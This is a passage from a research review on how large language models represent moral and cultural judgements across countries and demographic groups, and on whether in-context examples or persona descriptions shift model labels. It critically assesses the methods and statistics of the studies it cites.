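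In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) tested how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o could estimate the average person's answers to a questionnaire on the six moral foundations in each of 48 countries. They compared the estimates with the answers of 90,802 people. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers asked every question ten times, collected 103,680 responses and ran similar tests on Llama models and Gemini Pro. They also weighted the human answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

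For each country, the overall error was the Euclidean distance between the estimated and actual averages:

*d* = √Σ(*m*ₖ − *h*ₖ)²,

where *m*ₖ is the model's estimate for foundation *k* and *h*ₖ is the human average, both on a scale from 1 to 5. An error of 0.5 on all six foundations gives a distance of 1.22, about the same as an error of 1.2 on purity alone. The distance also doesn't show whether an estimate was too high or too low, so the direction of the errors needs separate figures.

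The models' estimates were furthest from people's actual responses in the Middle East and Sub-Saharan Africa. The models overestimated how much people in the United States, Canada and Australia care about morality overall, and underestimated it for Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. They tended to overestimate how much people in Western countries value care and authority. They underestimated how much people in most countries value equality and purity, especially in less Westernised ones. The pattern also appeared with data from 63 countries and with a different theory, which divides morality into seven kinds of cooperation, such as family duty and reciprocity.

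This study doesn't directly measure the models' default judgements, because the models were estimating other people's answers. A model could give typically American answers of its own and still estimate the Nigerian average correctly. The errors matter more for researchers who want to replace survey participants with a model, which Zewail and colleagues advise against.

The size of the errors also depends on how people use rating scales. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, note that people in some cultures may avoid extreme ratings. If Nigerians choose high ratings more readily than Australians on any subject, a model that does not adjust for this habit will seem to underestimate Nigerians' moral concern. This could explain some of the error in overall concern, but it explains less well why models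 overestimate some foundations and underestimate others in the same country. The respondents also answered online, so they may be better educated and more internationally connected than other people in their countries.

### Other comparisons between countries

Models' own answers to surveys provide more direct evidence of a Western default. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the answers of five GPT models most resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Such studies often use a cultural map, which combines the answers to ten survey questions into one point per country. A model's position on the map shows which national average it is closest to.

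Newer models also lean this way. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) found that models were more individualist than people surveyed in the same countries, by 0.92 points on a five-point scale for GPT-5.4, 0.89 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.46 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers calculated these differences by subtracting a survey figure from a composite score for each model's answers. If the two scales don't line up exactly, all three differences could be too large or too small, but this would not explain why Gemini's is about half the size of the others.

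Other results suggest that models can estimate national values well. In *EvalMORAAL*, Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri (2025) asked 20 models how acceptable 19 kinds of conduct are in each of 55 countries. Claude 3 Opus's ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the averages from the World Values Survey, which interviews people around the world about their values, and GPT-4o's had a correlation of 0.89.

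These correlations are less impressive than they look, because they reflect differences between topics as well as between countries. People in most countries probably find taking a bribe less acceptable than getting divorced. If a share *s* of the variation in the averages lies between topics, a model that predicts each topic's worldwide average for every country will have a correlation of √*s*, or 0.89 when *s* is 0.8. The regional difference is stronger evidence. The correlation averaged 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 elsewhere, as one would expect if models applied a Western ranking of topics everywhere.

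The result can also depend heavily on the method. *EvalMORAAL* reports a correlation of 0.75 for Llama 3.3 70B when the model gave a rating, and 0.66 when the researchers compared the probabilities it assigned to sentences such as "In Japan, divorce is always justifiable" and "In Japan, divorce is never justifiable". Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues had compared probabilities in nearly the same way, with the same survey and model, and found a correlation of 0.04. The 0.66 or the 0.04, or both, must be a poor guide to what the model has learned about moral differences.

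*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* (Münker, 2025) concludes that models flatten moral differences between cultures. Münker gave six open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families a 36-item moral foundations questionnaire, with a short prompt assigning a cultural background, and collected 50 sets of answers for each of 19 backgrounds. The results vary too much between models to support a general conclusion. The assigned background made a statistically significant difference on only two items for Mistral 7B, but on 21 for Llama 3.1 8B and 34 for Qwen 2.5 7B. A significant difference also shows only that the answers changed, not that they moved closer to those of people from that culture.

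The reported gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Japanese respondents is 4.335, but two averages on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. The calculation or the description of the measure is therefore wrong, which makes the sizes of the other gaps between models and people hard to trust too.

If the ranking of the gaps is still meaningful, it conflicts with the 48-country study's results for Africa. Qwen 2.5 7B came very close to South African respondents and Qwen 2.5 72B fairly close to Nigerian ones, whereas Zewail and colleagues found some of the largest errors in Sub-Saharan Africa. All of Münker's models did poorly on Japan, which also had the largest errors in the family survey of Dillion and colleagues.

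### Changing the language of the prompt

Prompting a model in a given language does not reliably produce the values of the people who speak it. In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 13 questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart, in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The model rated how far acts such as divorce or tax evasion can be justified, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and answered ten times in each language. For countries with several languages, they weighted the answers by the share of interviews in each, so Canada's score is 77% English and 23% French.

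The model's answers did vary between languages, but they matched people best in English-speaking and Western European countries. Differences between Western countries and the rest of the world were smaller in the model's answers than in the surveys. The pattern depended on the subject:

| Subject | The model's answers compared with the surveys |
|---|---|
| Tax evasion, fare dodging, benefit fraud, bribes | Much stricter in nearly all countries, with little variation |
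| Homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia, casual sex | Clustered in the range typical of Western countries |
| Death penalty, suicide, prostitution | More accepting than people outside the West |
| Political violence | Generally more accepting, with larger differences between countries |

The paper contradicts itself about the second row. It reports that the model was stricter than people outside the West, but also that Western publics are more accepting of these behaviours, so answers in the Western range should be more permissive than opinion elsewhere. It is therefore clearer that the model's answers vary too little than whether they are too strict or too permissive.

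Part of the convergence also follows from the method. Nigeria's score is 55% English and Kenya's is 86% English, so much of each comes from the same answers as the American score. Mexico's score is entirely Spanish and Spain's is 95% Spanish, so the model could hardly distinguish the two countries. These scores fairly describe what people get if they write to the model in Spanish without saying where they live, but they don't show that the model lacks information about how Mexicans and Spaniards differ.

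Poor translation of the questions is an unlikely explanation, because Vicario and colleagues used the surveys' own translations and used ChatGPT to translate only the short instructions. Zewail and colleagues also tested the effect of language, with 4,666 new participants in nine countries where English is not the main language. The models still underestimated the moral concerns of non-Western populations when prompted in local languages such as Arabic, Spanish and Urdu.

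The differences between languages may not be cultural. The languages in which GPT-4o-mini answered alike did not clearly correspond to language families, and changes much smaller than switching language can alter a model's moral answers. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' choices were highly sensitive to whether the prompt labelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". Oh and Demberg argue that this undermines earlier conclusions about models' moral judgements. A person's answer to a questionnaire is useful because it usually reflects an attitude that also shows up elsewhere. If relabelling the options changes a model's answer, the answer may depend more on the prompt than on any lasting tendency of the model. A lean that persists across many wordings, as the liberal lean on covid-19 did across ten prompts, is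 better evidence of a default.

### Age, income and race

*How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B, with 100 American annotators on 400 everyday moral rules. Fifty of the annotators labelled each rule. Annotators and models estimated how many people would agree with a rule, choosing one of five options from under 1% to over 90%. The study therefore compares their beliefs about what others think, not their own moral verdicts.

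For each rule, the researchers took a group's most common answer and counted how many options away it was from the model's answer. The table shows which group was closest to most of the models.

| Characteristic | Closest group | Number of models |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 18 to 29 | 9 of 11 |
| Income | $75,000 to $100,000 | 8 of 11 |
| Education | Bachelor's degree | 9 of 11 |
| Marital status | Never married | 11 of 11 |
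| Children | None | 11 of 11 |
| Gender | Female | 6 of 11 |

Galarnyk and colleagues conclude that models' judgements are closest to those of younger, wealthier adults. The age result is more consistent than the income result, because GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to people earning under $30,000. The groups in the table also overlap, since young adults are more likely to be single and childless, so the table doesn't contain six independent findings.

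The sample makes even the result for age uncertain. A group that makes up a tenth of the annotators supplies only about five answers per rule, and the annotators agreed no more than chance would predict (Krippendorff's alpha was −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The most common of those five answers therefore depends largely on chance. This tends to make small groups look further from the models than large ones, even if their members hold the same views. The table also doesn't show how much closer the closest group was.

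Prompt wording had large effects here too. On rules drawn from a confessions forum, Llama 3.1 8B's answers were on average 0.77 options away from the annotators' most common answer with the basic prompt, but 2.56 away with a prompt that described the options. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, presenting the descriptions in a table reduced the distance from 1.73 to 0.61.

Larger datasets give firmer evidence about race. *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (Schäfer, Combs and colleagues, 2024) compared ratings by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with those of three annotators per text. The ratings used five-point scales and covered the offensiveness of 1,500 texts and the politeness of 3,717 others. The models' ratings were further from those of Black annotators than from those of White annotators, by about 0.2 points for offensiveness and 0.15 for politeness. The distance did not differ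 significantly by gender. For offensiveness, it also grew by about 0.01 points with each year of an annotator's age, or roughly 0.4 points over 40 years, which is more than the racial difference.

Some of the racial difference could arise because a group whose members disagree more will be further from any single answer. However, *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) also found a racial difference when it compared open models with each group's whole label distribution. All the base models and most of the assistant versions were closer to White annotators than to Black or Asian ones, and gender again made almost no difference.

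In age, base models were generally closest to the oldest annotators, while most assistants were closest to the youngest. This fits the results for the assistants that Schäfer and Galarnyk tested, and it means a model's default can change during post-training.

We can infer little about individuals from these group differences. Schäfer and colleagues found that age, gender, race, occupation and education together explained little of the variation in how far annotators' judgements were from the models', and they could not identify a clear default persona. Small differences can still matter if they are consistently in the same direction. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared models with people on what counts as reasonable in law. It found that strong demographic differences on single questions were relatively rare, but small ones added up across 25 questions. A company that uses a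 model to moderate millions of comments could therefore disadvantage one group slightly but systematically.

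## Why do examples in the prompt often fail to change a model's judgement?

The simplest way to bring a model's judgements closer to a particular person's is to put some texts that person has labelled into the prompt. With moral and emotional labels, this often changes the model's answers less than one would expect. Some of the evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because many of the prompts used majority-vote labels, which don't show how any one person judges.

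### How to measure what the examples change

A model's answers can match a person's labels because the examples showed how that person judges, or because the model would have given the same answers anyway. Researchers can separate the two by running almost the same prompt twice:

1. They put a number of texts in the prompt, say 45, each with the person's label.
2. They shuffle the labels among the texts and have the model label some new texts. These answers are the model's prior. The prompt still shows which labels exist and how common each one is, but not which kinds of text receive them.
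3. They return each label to its own text, leave everything else as it was, and have the model label the new texts again. These answers are the model's posterior.
4. They compare both sets of answers with the person's own labels for the new texts.

Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024), in *The Strong Pull of Prior Knowledge in Large Language Models*, applied this idea to emotion recognition, using merged labels instead of one person's. They built on a 2022 experiment in which random labels in the prompt barely reduced accuracy on simpler tasks. That result suggested that models use examples mainly to recognise the task.

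The researchers measure the overlap between two sets of labels, *A* and *B*, as the share of all their labels that appear in both, averaged over texts:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

Two differences between these scores matter most:

gain = J(posterior, person) − J(prior, person)

pull of the prior = J(posterior, prior) − J(posterior, person)

Suppose a person labels a comment "anger" and "sadness", and the model answers "anger" whether the examples in the prompt have real or shuffled labels. The posterior overlaps with the person's labels by 0.5 and with the prior by 1, so the gain is 0 and the pull is 0.5. If the model instead answers "anger, sadness" with the real labels and still answers "anger" with the shuffled ones, the gain is 0.5 and the pull is −0.5.

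The pull can be positive even when the examples had an effect. People's inconsistency limits how closely any model can match them, but not how closely a model's two sets of answers can match each other. If a person would repeat only 75% of their own labels, even a model that had learned their habits perfectly would match about 75% of them. Its prior and posterior might still agree on 80% of the texts because most of the texts are easy. The gain is therefore better evidence of learning than the pull.

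The prior is also only an approximation. Chochlakis and colleagues found that a model's answers varied about as much between different sets of random labels as between prompts with different real examples.

### The pull of the prior, with and without reasoning

The 2024 emotion study tested Gemma 7B, OLMo 7B, Llama 2 (13B and 70B) and GPT-3.5. It used 886 tweets with 11 possible emotions and 800 GoEmotions comments with the emotions pooled into seven. Most prompts contained 5, 15 or 25 examples.

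Real labels seldom produced better answers than random ones. For GPT-3.5, the gain was essentially zero regardless of the number of examples, and its answers were much closer to its prior than to the human labels. This was still true on the tweets when the prompt contained 85 examples chosen for their similarity to the text being judged. The prior had a stronger influence on Llama 2 70B than on the 13B version, and only smaller models were ever closer to the human labels than to their own prior. This pattern runs against the usual expectation that larger models learn better from a prompt, although a few models are not enough to establish a general rule about size.

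Chochlakis and colleagues also replaced the labels in the prompt with the model's own prior answers, and scored its new answers against that labelling scheme. GPT-3.5 scored almost twice as high as it had on the human labels, so the format and the number of emotions were not what held it back. But this doesn't show that it learned the scheme from the examples, since it would have given similar answers without them.

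Demux, a small BERT-based model trained on these datasets, did more than 50% better on GoEmotions than the large models did with 25 similar examples. But Demux also had far more examples to learn from, having trained on more than 40,000 labelled comments. Its result shows that a model can learn a pattern from the human labels, but not that 25 examples are enough to do so.

Examples can fail to change a model's judgement even when they give reasons as well as conclusions. In *Larger Language Models Don't Care How You Think*, Chochlakis, Maruthu Pandiyan and colleagues (2024) had experts write a short line of reasoning for each example, which the prompt placed between the text and its label. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT families on 100 comments from GoEmotions and 100 from the Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus. The reasoning brought no improvement on the moral labels,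 and on the emotion labels it clearly helped only the smallest model.

The researchers then shuffled the reasoning as well as the labels. When given the properly ordered prompts, the Llama 3 and GPT models gave answers closer to their own answers to the scrambled prompts than to the human labels. Two experts judged GPT-4o mini's reasoning relevant and plausible for 99% of the moral texts with proper examples, and for 81% with scrambled ones. For emotions, the figures were 95% and 89%. A plausible explanation from a model is therefore poor evidence that it has adopted the way of thinking in the examples.

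Scrambling the examples did have a large effect on whether GPT-4o mini's label followed from its own reasoning. On the moral texts, it did so 87% of the time with proper examples but only 48% with scrambled ones. So the model did learn something from the prompt, at least that labels need not follow from reasons.

Chochlakis and colleagues infer from the earlier results that in-context learning "is unable to incorporate divergent perspectives". That conclusion goes beyond the evidence because the examples had merged labels, so the prompt may have contained no single perspective for the models to incorporate.

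### How a majority vote can hide a consistent rule

Suppose four annotators label texts for the moral concern "authority". A and B mark it whenever a text mentions an officer, while C and D mark it only when someone disobeys. Three of the four label each text, and the majority decides the final label.

| Text | Labelled by | Votes for authority | Merged label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The officer gave us directions." | A, B, C | 2 of 3 | Authority |
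| "The officer waved us through." | A, C, D | 1 of 3 | No authority |

The two texts are alike in every way that matters to any of the four annotators, yet their merged labels are opposite. Two of the four possible groups of three annotators produce each label. If annotators are assigned at random, about half of all texts with an officer and no disobedience will be labelled "authority". No rule based on the text alone can predict those labels better than a coin toss, even though each annotator is consistent. It would be sensible for a model to treat the labels as noise and rely on its prior. If the prompt contained only A's labels, the rule would be easy to see.

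Real panels can produce the same effect when the people who label one text differ systematically from those who label the next. For example, if some texts happen to go mostly to Democrats and others mostly to Republicans, the merged labels switch between two outlooks with no sign of the switch in the text.

### Replacing merged labels with one person's

In *Aggregation Artifacts in Subjective Tasks Collapse Large Language Models' Posteriors*, Chochlakis, Potamianos and colleagues (2024) tested whether merging causes this problem in practice. They compared merged labels with the labels of five annotators from the moral corpus and six from GoEmotions, again with the emotions pooled into seven. They chose annotators who had labelled many of the same texts, so that the prompts could contain the same 45 texts in the same order and differ only in the labels. They tested GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo,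 Llama 2 (7B and 70B) and Llama 3 (8B and 70B).

For each model, the researchers ranked the merged labels alongside each individual annotator's labels by how well the model's answers matched them. The table gives the merged labels' average rank across the six models, where 1 is the best match.

| | Moral labels (6 sets, middle rank 3.5) | Emotion labels (7 sets, middle rank 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Match with the prior | 4.7 | 4.0 |
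| Match with the posterior | 5.3 | 4.7 |
| Gain from prior to posterior | 4.0 | 3.8 |

After receiving the real labels, models usually matched most individual annotators better than they matched the majority. On the moral corpus, the merged set of majority labels ranked last for three of the six models and never higher than fourth. On GoEmotions, it ranked fifth or sixth out of seven for five models and second for the other.

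The last row of the table supports the hypothesis less well. If inconsistent labels prevented learning, the merged labels should have gained clearly less than the annotators' own labels, but their gains were close to the middle. Chochlakis and colleagues reply that labels far from a model's prior usually gain more, so the merged labels should have gained more than average. Their data do show this tendency, but part of it is a statistical effect, because when a prior score is too low by chance, the gain measured from it is too large.

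The models tended to do better with annotators who differed more from the majority, often showing larger gains. The researchers calculated 24 correlations between an annotator's similarity to the merged labels and either the model's final match with that annotator or the gain in that match. Seventeen were negative, six of them significantly, and only one positive correlation was significant. These annotators differed from the merged labels, but they did not necessarily belong to a social minority.

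These correlations are fragile. Each one covers five or six people, and the researchers treated three runs per person as separate data points, which makes chance patterns look more reliable than they are. The researchers also did not correct for testing many correlations. In a smaller experiment with 15 examples that included reasoning, some correlations with similarity to the majority were positive and others were negative.

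The models showed the clearest sign of learning with one annotator of the moral corpus, who often marked authority when a text merely mentioned an authority figure. The researchers noticed this habit while writing the reasoning for the examples and stated it there. They then compared the models' F1 on this annotator's authority labels with F1 on the same annotator's equality labels, where they had noticed no clear habit. The averages below cover all six models, each with and without reasoning in the prompt.

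| Label | Prior F1 | Posterior F1 | Settings that improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 0.19 | 0.30 | 11 of 12 |
| Equality | 0.21 | 0.27 | 9 of 12 |

The gain for authority was larger and much steadier. For equality, one model's score fell from 0.52 to 0.20. Chochlakis and colleagues caution that this annotator also used the authority label more often, which could have made it easier to learn. But the random labels in the prior prompts came from the same annotator, so they should have included authority about as often, and frequency alone should have raised the prior score too. An F1 of 0.30 is still low, so the models picked up only part of a habit that the researchers could recognise and describe.

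Using individual annotators' labels did not bring the language models up to the level of small trained models. Even when the researchers picked the annotator whom the language models matched best, Demux remained far ahead.

The tests were also small, with 71 to 100 texts per group of annotators. The comparison is correlational, since annotators differ in more ways than their agreement with the majority. To save memory, the researchers stored each weight of the open models in 4 bits instead of the usual 16, and they saw no reason for this compression to affect some labels more than others. But in their own check on Llama 3 8B, the model's F1 on the merged moral labels was 0.08 at 4 bits, lower than for any of the three annotators checked, and 0.12 at 8 bits, level with two of them. The margins of error are wide, but compression may have contributed to the merged labels' poor ranking.

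### Following a person's labelling habits

Newer models have followed individuals more successfully on other tasks. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B ten examples of one annotator's past labels and had them predict that person's next ones. The four datasets covered sarcasm, irony, paraphrase and whether one sentence follows from another. With examples spread across the annotator's usual labels, GPT-4o's error was 0.17 on sarcasm and 0.14 on paraphrase, compared with 0.24 and 0.36 for always giving the most frequent label. On irony, its advantage was small (0.30 compared with 0.32), and the other two models did worse than that rule, perhaps because they handled some of the dataset's nine languages poorly.

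The models also reproduced individual annotators' habits. One paraphrase annotator used the middle rating, 0, far more than the others, and the models tended to do the same when predicting that person's labels. They never predicted 0 for two annotators who rarely used it.

This is adaptation to a person, but some of it may be shallow. A model can learn from the labels alone that someone often answers 0, without connecting any label to its text. Labels shuffled among the texts would show the same habit, but Ignatev and colleagues did not run that comparison. They found that models often predicted unanimous labels for texts that looked simple but had divided people. In one example, someone recalls when a silver rupee was a day's pay, and another user replies, "How old are you?" Most annotators called the reply ironic, though the first post gives no obvious reason for an ironic reply.

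### When a model fails to repeat a label it was given

In *Humans Hallucinate Too*, Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) made the examples as helpful as possible by including the answer. The first example in each prompt was the text the model had to label, together with its label. The instructions asked the model to identify the emotions or moral concerns in the text, not to copy the label. The researchers call this test "Label-in-a-Haystack".

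The larger models often failed to repeat the label in the prompt. On the tweet dataset with 11 emotions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 70B reproduced the dataset's labels much better when the prompt contained them than when it didn't, but still not perfectly. They reproduced random labels far less often. When the prompt contained a random label, their answers were closer to the dataset's real label, which the prompt did not contain, than to the random one. Smaller models copied both kinds of label more often.

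Chochlakis and colleagues propose using these failures to find and correct annotation errors. They count a label as reasonable if someone who would choose differently can still accept reasoning that leads to it. They treat a label as suspect if a model does not repeat it, and propose the model's own answer as the correction.

Some of the results support this use. On GoEmotions and the moral corpus, most models repeated different annotators' labels at similarly high rates, even though some annotators' labels overlapped by only 0.43. The models rejected merged labels more often, as one would expect if merging creates labels that don't fit the other examples. Human raters also tended to find labels less reasonable if GPT-4 or GPT-4o mini had rejected them, and to prefer the models' replacements.

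However, a careless mistake and a sincere but rare reading can both be improbable under a model's prior, and the test can't distinguish between them. Similar acceptance rates don't resolve this ambiguity, because the few labels that a model rejects could be the ones that make each annotator distinctive. The human raters were six male student researchers aged 20 to 28. Their preferences show that they found the replacements more natural, which doesn't mean the original annotators had made mistakes.

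When the researchers replaced rejected labels only in the training data, Demux's F1 fell from 0.652 to 0.642 on GoEmotions and from 0.689 to 0.680 on the tweets. This is also hard to reconcile with simple error correction, because cleaner training labels should have made the untouched test labels easier to predict. The score rose, by 0.001 and 0.003, only when the researchers also replaced labels in the test data.

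The risk of erasing minority readings is most visible in a dataset of sentences with reclaimed LGBTQ+ slurs. Each sentence has one label for whether it is harmful if the writer belongs to the group, and another for whether it is harmful if the writer does not. The prompts never mentioned the writer, but they contained examples labelled from one of these standpoints. The more capable models could work out from the examples that an insider's use was harmless, and they improved with more examples, so examples can convey a perspective. But the models did noticeably worse with insider labels than with outsider ones, so an automatic correction would more often overwrite the judgement that a reclaimed slur is harmless.

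The way to find out whether a rejected label is an error is to ask the person who gave it, much as *VariErr NLI* had annotators review their own explanations. Chochlakis and colleagues recommend showing the annotator the text again later and letting them confirm or change the label, instead of always accepting the model's correction.

### Examples and instructions about disagreement

A prompt can also show the model how people disagree, instead of giving it one person's judgement. *Bridging the Gap* (Muscato, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on hate speech, offensive language and abuse of chatbots, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo, Llama 3, Gemma and DeepSeek). Some prompts told the model that the task was subjective and that it should consider different perspectives, such as those of Muslim immigrants. Some also gave it the role of an expert. There was one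 example for each possible label. The examples showed the merged label, a list of every annotator's label, or the share of annotators who chose each label.

The table shows the Jensen–Shannon divergence between people and DeepSeek 7B, the best model on these two datasets. The model gave one merged label, and the researchers used its probabilities as the distribution. Lower values mean closer agreement.

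| Prompt | Hate speech, no examples | Hate speech, with examples | Offensive language, no examples | Offensive language, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Standard, expert role | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| Several perspectives | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Several perspectives, expert role | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.18 |

Examples always helped the standard prompts, but they made less difference when the prompt mentioned several perspectives, and in one case they made the match worse. With the expert role, mentioning several perspectives halved the divergence on offensive language but slightly increased it on hate speech. The results for abuse are harder to use because the table gives identical divergences for DeepSeek without examples and OLMo with examples, which is probably a copying error.

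Examples that showed the share of annotators who chose each label did not reliably teach the models to estimate those shares. Muscato and colleagues report cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives little probability to labels that people chose. The best models' cross-entropy was higher with such examples than without them on hate speech (0.97 against 0.52) and offensive language (1.25 against 0.32), and only slightly lower on abuse (0.39 against 0.42). Models asked for shares often gave stock answers such as 90% and 10%, and models asked for every annotator's label often gave all the annotators the same one.

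In a follow-up with the same four models, Muscato, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing All Sides*, added Arabic tweets labelled for sexism and Italian posts labelled for irony. The best prompts that mentioned several perspectives now beat the best standard prompts on all five datasets. Merged labels worked best in English, while shares or individual labels worked best in Arabic and Italian. The effect of adding examples to the best prompts remained small on most datasets:

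| Dataset | Best divergence, no examples | Best divergence, with examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (English) | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Offensive language (English) | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Abuse of chatbots (English) | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Sexism (Arabic) | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Irony (Italian) | 0.13 | 0.13 |

The configuration with the large improvement on Arabic sexism predicted the majority's yes-or-no label correctly only 51% of the time, so its low divergence probably came from answers near the middle, not from recognising which tweets divided people. Muscato and colleagues also selected the best of many combinations of model, label format and examples, which makes differences of 0.01 to 0.03 hard to interpret. Neither study used shuffled labels, so the examples may have helped by clarifying the task rather than by showing how people judge.

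Other work offers some evidence that instructing a model to consider other views helps. *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) reports that telling a reasoning model to think about annotators' diverse perspectives improved its predictions by a small but statistically significant margin.

Ni and colleagues also ran their test of stated shares with five examples in each prompt: two where people had agreed on yes, two where they had agreed on no, and one where they had disagreed. The table shows in how many of 15 comparisons the examples improved the results for each kind of label.

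| Label | Smaller gap, random texts | Smaller gap, divided texts | Better at identifying divided texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 80% | 53% | 80% |
| Positive emotion | 60% | 67% | 53% |
| Negative emotion | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Ambiguous emotion | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| Better chatbot reply | 0% | 0% | 27% |

Examples helped with hate speech and, on divided texts, with positive emotions. They nearly always worsened results for ambiguous emotions and chatbot replies. Their average effect also depended on how the model answered. On divided texts about negative emotion, examples reduced the gap from 0.279 to 0.227 when ordinary models answered directly, but increased it from 0.217 to 0.234 when they reasoned step by step. The gap for reasoning-trained models hardly changed (0.261 and 0.260).

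Ni and colleagues could not explain why the effect varied so much between tasks. The choice of examples may be part of the reason. In four of the five, the annotators all agreed, which could bias a model towards predicting agreement. That bias suits hate speech, where most posts are clearly harmless and models without examples tended to overestimate how many people would object, but it would make predictions worse on tasks where people often disagree.

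### The explanations that remain

Models can learn a way of judging from a prompt, at least in part, as the authority annotator and the reclaimed slurs both show for moral judgements. A general inability to learn from examples therefore can't explain why examples often fail. A lack of reasoning in the examples can't explain it either, since adding reasoning helped only the smallest of the models tested on emotion labels.

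Merging different people's labels partly explains the failure. It explains why the models matched majority labels less closely than they matched most individuals' labels, and why they were less likely to repeat merged labels. But it can't explain why scores stayed low when every label in the prompt came from one person.

The model's prior still matters even then. In the experiment with individual annotators, models tended to match a person better after receiving that person's real labels if they had already matched that person better beforehand. This relationship was statistically significant in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The examples adjusted the model's prior more than they replaced it, so a person whose judgements are far from the default may gain more from giving examples and still end up with a worse match than someone the model agreed with from the start.

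The experiments can't show where that starting point comes from. All six models had been post-trained on human preferences, which may itself make models less steerable, so the starting point could reflect this training as well as the text they learned from earlier.

A prompt may also contain too little information about the person. If someone marks loyalty in one text out of 20, a prompt with 45 examples will contain only about two cases of it, and many different rules could explain those two cases. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) reports related evidence from the explanations that annotators wrote for their labels in *VariErr NLI*. A classifier identified the annotator much more accurately from a group of annotations than from a single one, so habits that are hard to see in one example become clear over many.

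GPT-3.5's failure to improve with 85 examples does not rule out this explanation, because the labels on those examples were merged across annotators. If merging had hidden the annotators' rules, more merged labels would not have revealed them. A fairer test would give a model several hundred labels from one person and compare the results with those from shuffled labels. Researchers can also train models to learn from a rater's examples, which changes the model's weights and not only the prompt.

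Finally, the measurements may miss changes in judgement that are too small to alter the model's written answer. In the shuffling experiments, the researchers set the temperature to 0 and compared only the labels that the models wrote. If one person's examples raised the probability of "sadness" from 10% to 40%, the written answer could stay the same. Models that list several emotions also tend to put almost all the probability on one label at a time, which makes such shifts harder to detect.

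## Does describing a person or group in the prompt help?

In persona prompting, a user describes a person and asks the model to answer as they would, instead of showing it how that person has labelled other texts. The description may give demographic facts such as age and race, a fuller account of the person's life, or a statement of their values. Demographic facts are the easiest to collect, but they usually carry little information about how a particular person will judge a text. Descriptions of values carry more, though researchers have mostly had to derive them from people's earlier answers.

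### Naming a group

POPQUORN is a dataset built to study how people's backgrounds affect their labels. It contains 45,000 annotations from 1,484 Americans, with each annotator's age, gender, race, occupation and education. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) used its five-point ratings of how offensive Reddit comments are and how polite emails are. Nine models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, rated each text twice, first with a prompt that named no group and then with one that asked, for example, how offensive a White person would find the text. The researchers then compared the answers with that group's average rating.

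Naming the group had no consistent effect. It improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Asian and Black annotators found the comments. For Black annotators, it made no difference to GPT-4's predictions of offensiveness and worsened both models' predictions of politeness.

These group averages are noisy. Each comment has about nine annotators, and Black annotators gave roughly one rating in eight, so their average for a comment is often one person's rating. Noise could hide a small benefit, but it doesn't easily explain why some predictions became significantly worse. GPT-3.5 and the Tulu 2 models also refused fairly often, especially when the prompt asked how Black people would rate offensiveness. All nine models date from 2024 or earlier.

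*LLM-as-a-Demographic* found a clearer pattern in newer open assistant models. Describing the annotator moved their predictions towards the label distributions of majority groups and away from those of minority groups. The effect was strongest for offensiveness, where naming two characteristics produced a larger shift than naming one. These opposite effects nearly cancelled out when averaged over all groups, so the average score alone would make the descriptions seem to have almost no effect.

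A description can also change a model's answers even when it contains no useful information. Schäfer and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet placebo descriptions, which listed a person's height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and something they enjoy. Real demographic descriptions changed the ratings by an average of 0.16 to 0.25 points on the five-point scales, and the placebos sometimes changed them by more. But the demographic changes were more systematic. Claude's politeness ratings changed by 0.16 points for annotators aged 18 to 24 and by 0.26 for those over 65, while the placebo changes followed no such pattern.

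### Predicting 16,000 survey respondents

Dillion and colleagues ran a much larger test on the international family survey. They described 500 real respondents from each of 32 countries to Llama 3.3 70B by sex, age, country, education, employment, religion and whether they lived in a city or the countryside. The model answered 36 questions as each of these 16,000 people, and the researchers could compare 547,419 of its answers with the person's own.

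The correlation was 0.28, and the mean squared error was 1.84, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 1.4 points on scales of around five points. Even 0.28 probably overstates how much the seven facts helped, because it was calculated across all the questions together. Most people agree with some statements and not with others, so a model that predicted the usual answer to each question for everyone would also get a positive correlation.

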